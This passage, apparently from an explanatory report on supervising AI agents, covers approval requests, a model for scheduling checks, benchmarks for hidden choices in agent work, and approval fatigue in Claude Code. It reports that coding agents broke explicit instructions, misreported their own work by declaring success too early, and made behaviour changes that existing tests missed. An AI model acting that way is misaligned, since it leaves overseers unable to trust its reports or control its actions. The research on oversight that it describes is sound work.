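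Unsafe requests are presumably much rarer in real work than in the experiment. Suppose they make up 10 of every 1,000 requests, and people behave as they did in the experiment. Showing them the full request instead of a short description would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but it would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests and add nearly five hours of reading. That may be worthwhile if each unsafe approval leaks customers' data, but not for routine edits, so it is best to show the full request only for actions that could do serious harm.

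### How often to check

An operator can also check the agent's work at chosen points, even if the agent hasn't asked for anything. Checking after every step takes up the time the agent was supposed to save, but if the operator checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of checks as a problem of minimising expected time.

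They first watched eight people supervise agents and saw a regular pattern. People confirmed whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work. The model has a variable for each part:

- *p* is the chance that the agent gets a step right;
- *t*_confirm is the time it takes to check the result so far;
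- *t*_diagnose is the time it takes to inspect one step when looking for the error;
- *t*_correct is the time it takes to tell the agent what to fix;
- *t*_redo is the time the agent needs to repeat one step.

These values can differ from step to step, but here they are constant. Suppose the operator knows that everything up to step *i* is right and will next check after step *j*. The expected time still to spend is

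T(*i*, *j*) = *t*_confirm + P(no error) × V(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) *t*_diagnose + *t*_correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) *t*_redo + V(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and V is the expected time from a given point if the operator picks the best moments to check from then on. The program starts at the last step and works backwards.

For example, take a task with four steps, each with a 90% chance of being right. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 30. We can leave out *t*_correct because the operator has to correct every error whenever they check. With only the last step left, there is a 10% chance of having to inspect it, redo it and check again, so

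V(3) = 10 + 0.1 × [5 + 30 + V(3)], which gives V(3) = 15 seconds.

Continuing back to the start gives the following totals, which exclude the agent's first run through the task.

| When the operator checks | Each step 90% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 60 s | 42 s |
| After step 2, then at the end | 47 s | 22 s |
| Only at the end | 53 s | 14 s |

One check halfway is best for the less reliable agent, and a single check at the end is best for the more reliable one. The best number of checks therefore falls as agents improve. A clear explanation can make more checks worthwhile, because it shortens confirmation and diagnosis.

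Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule of checks on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time on average than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the schedule. It reduced task time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Every run in this comparison seems to have contained a mistake. The researchers' estimates of the agents' accuracy imply that about a third of runs in real use would have none. The average saving would then be smaller, because extra checks on those runs only add time.

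The model also assumes that the operator recognises an error when checking and that the agent can redo the work. In the first study, people failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 runs. The deleted orders cannot be recovered, so an irreversible action needs its own check, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as a next step.

### What a summary leaves out

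After a long run, an operator may base the final review largely on the agent's summary. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns, which they define as problems that led the developer to object or correct the agent. They found 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them, as in step 3 of the session above, and had misreported its own work in 23%, for example by declaring success too early. Breakdowns became rarer over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Of the problems that the logs show were fixed, 91% required the developer to push back.

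These figures cover only problems that the developer noticed, so they don't show how often summaries are wrong. If nobody realises that the orders page now leaves out old orders, nobody objects and the error isn't counted.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-part benchmark to test whether AI models can find important choices that the user was never told about.

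| Part | Method | Example of a hidden choice |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Delete requirements from a program's description, so that the code contains choices the description doesn't mention | How to score unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking |
| SilentSwap | Change five of a program's documented behaviors without causing any existing test to fail | Accepting answers with a similar meaning when the description requires an exact match |
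| FeedbackTrace | Cut off the record of a real session just before the user objects | Deleting saved data during a clean-up |

SilentSwap contains 500 changes to what programs do, and the existing tests caught none of them. This is direct evidence against treating passed tests as proof that a program's behavior hasn't changed.

On the 100 real sessions, eight AI models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision that the user needed to check. Sun and colleagues then grouped the record by activity, linking what the user had asked for to what the agent did and reported. This raised the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best was still 0.52. An operator who relies on a second AI model to list the important choices can therefore expect it to miss some. The benchmark didn't test whether people make better decisions with such a list.

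A useful summary for the final review would list the choices the agent made where the instructions left them open, any departures from the instructions, and anything the agent didn't check. Each item would link to the relevant change so that the reviewer can verify it, since an agent that misreports its work can also misreport its choices.

### Asking less often and explaining more

Frequent requests can turn approval into a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and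 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is what one would expect if approval becomes a habit. But about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, so repetition can't be the only cause. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment that wasn't their own. Asking less often would not fix either problem. An explanation might help people who didn't understand the command, but the experiment didn't compare requests with and without explanations.

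Anthropic chose to have Claude Code ask users for approval less often. Since August 2026, an automatic check has reviewed each action by default in new sessions on most individual and team plans. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. The check blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agents run for longer, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

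Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that constant requests wear people out, but worry that operators who stop taking part lose track of the situation and, over time, lose the skills they need to judge it. They recommend deliberate friction at important moments, displays that help people catch up, and organisational measures such as rotating supervisors. Their concern is reasonable, because someone who hears from an agent once an hour, much like a remote driver who joins a scene halfway through, needs more context with each request than someone who has followed every step.

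The evidence for asking for approval less often is stronger than the evidence for explaining more. Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that fuller requests prevent unsafe approvals, but each participant saw only 12 requests, too few to show whether people would still read fuller requests after months of use. None of these studies tested less frequent requests and fuller explanations together.

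People do seem to engage with some requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Plans are more a matter of preference, which probably explains part of the gap. But a plan also comes before the work begins, covers the whole approach and gives the operator a real choice. A request to delete the old orders could also provide some context and a choice by stating that the page no longer uses them, that no backup exists and that the agent could archive them instead.
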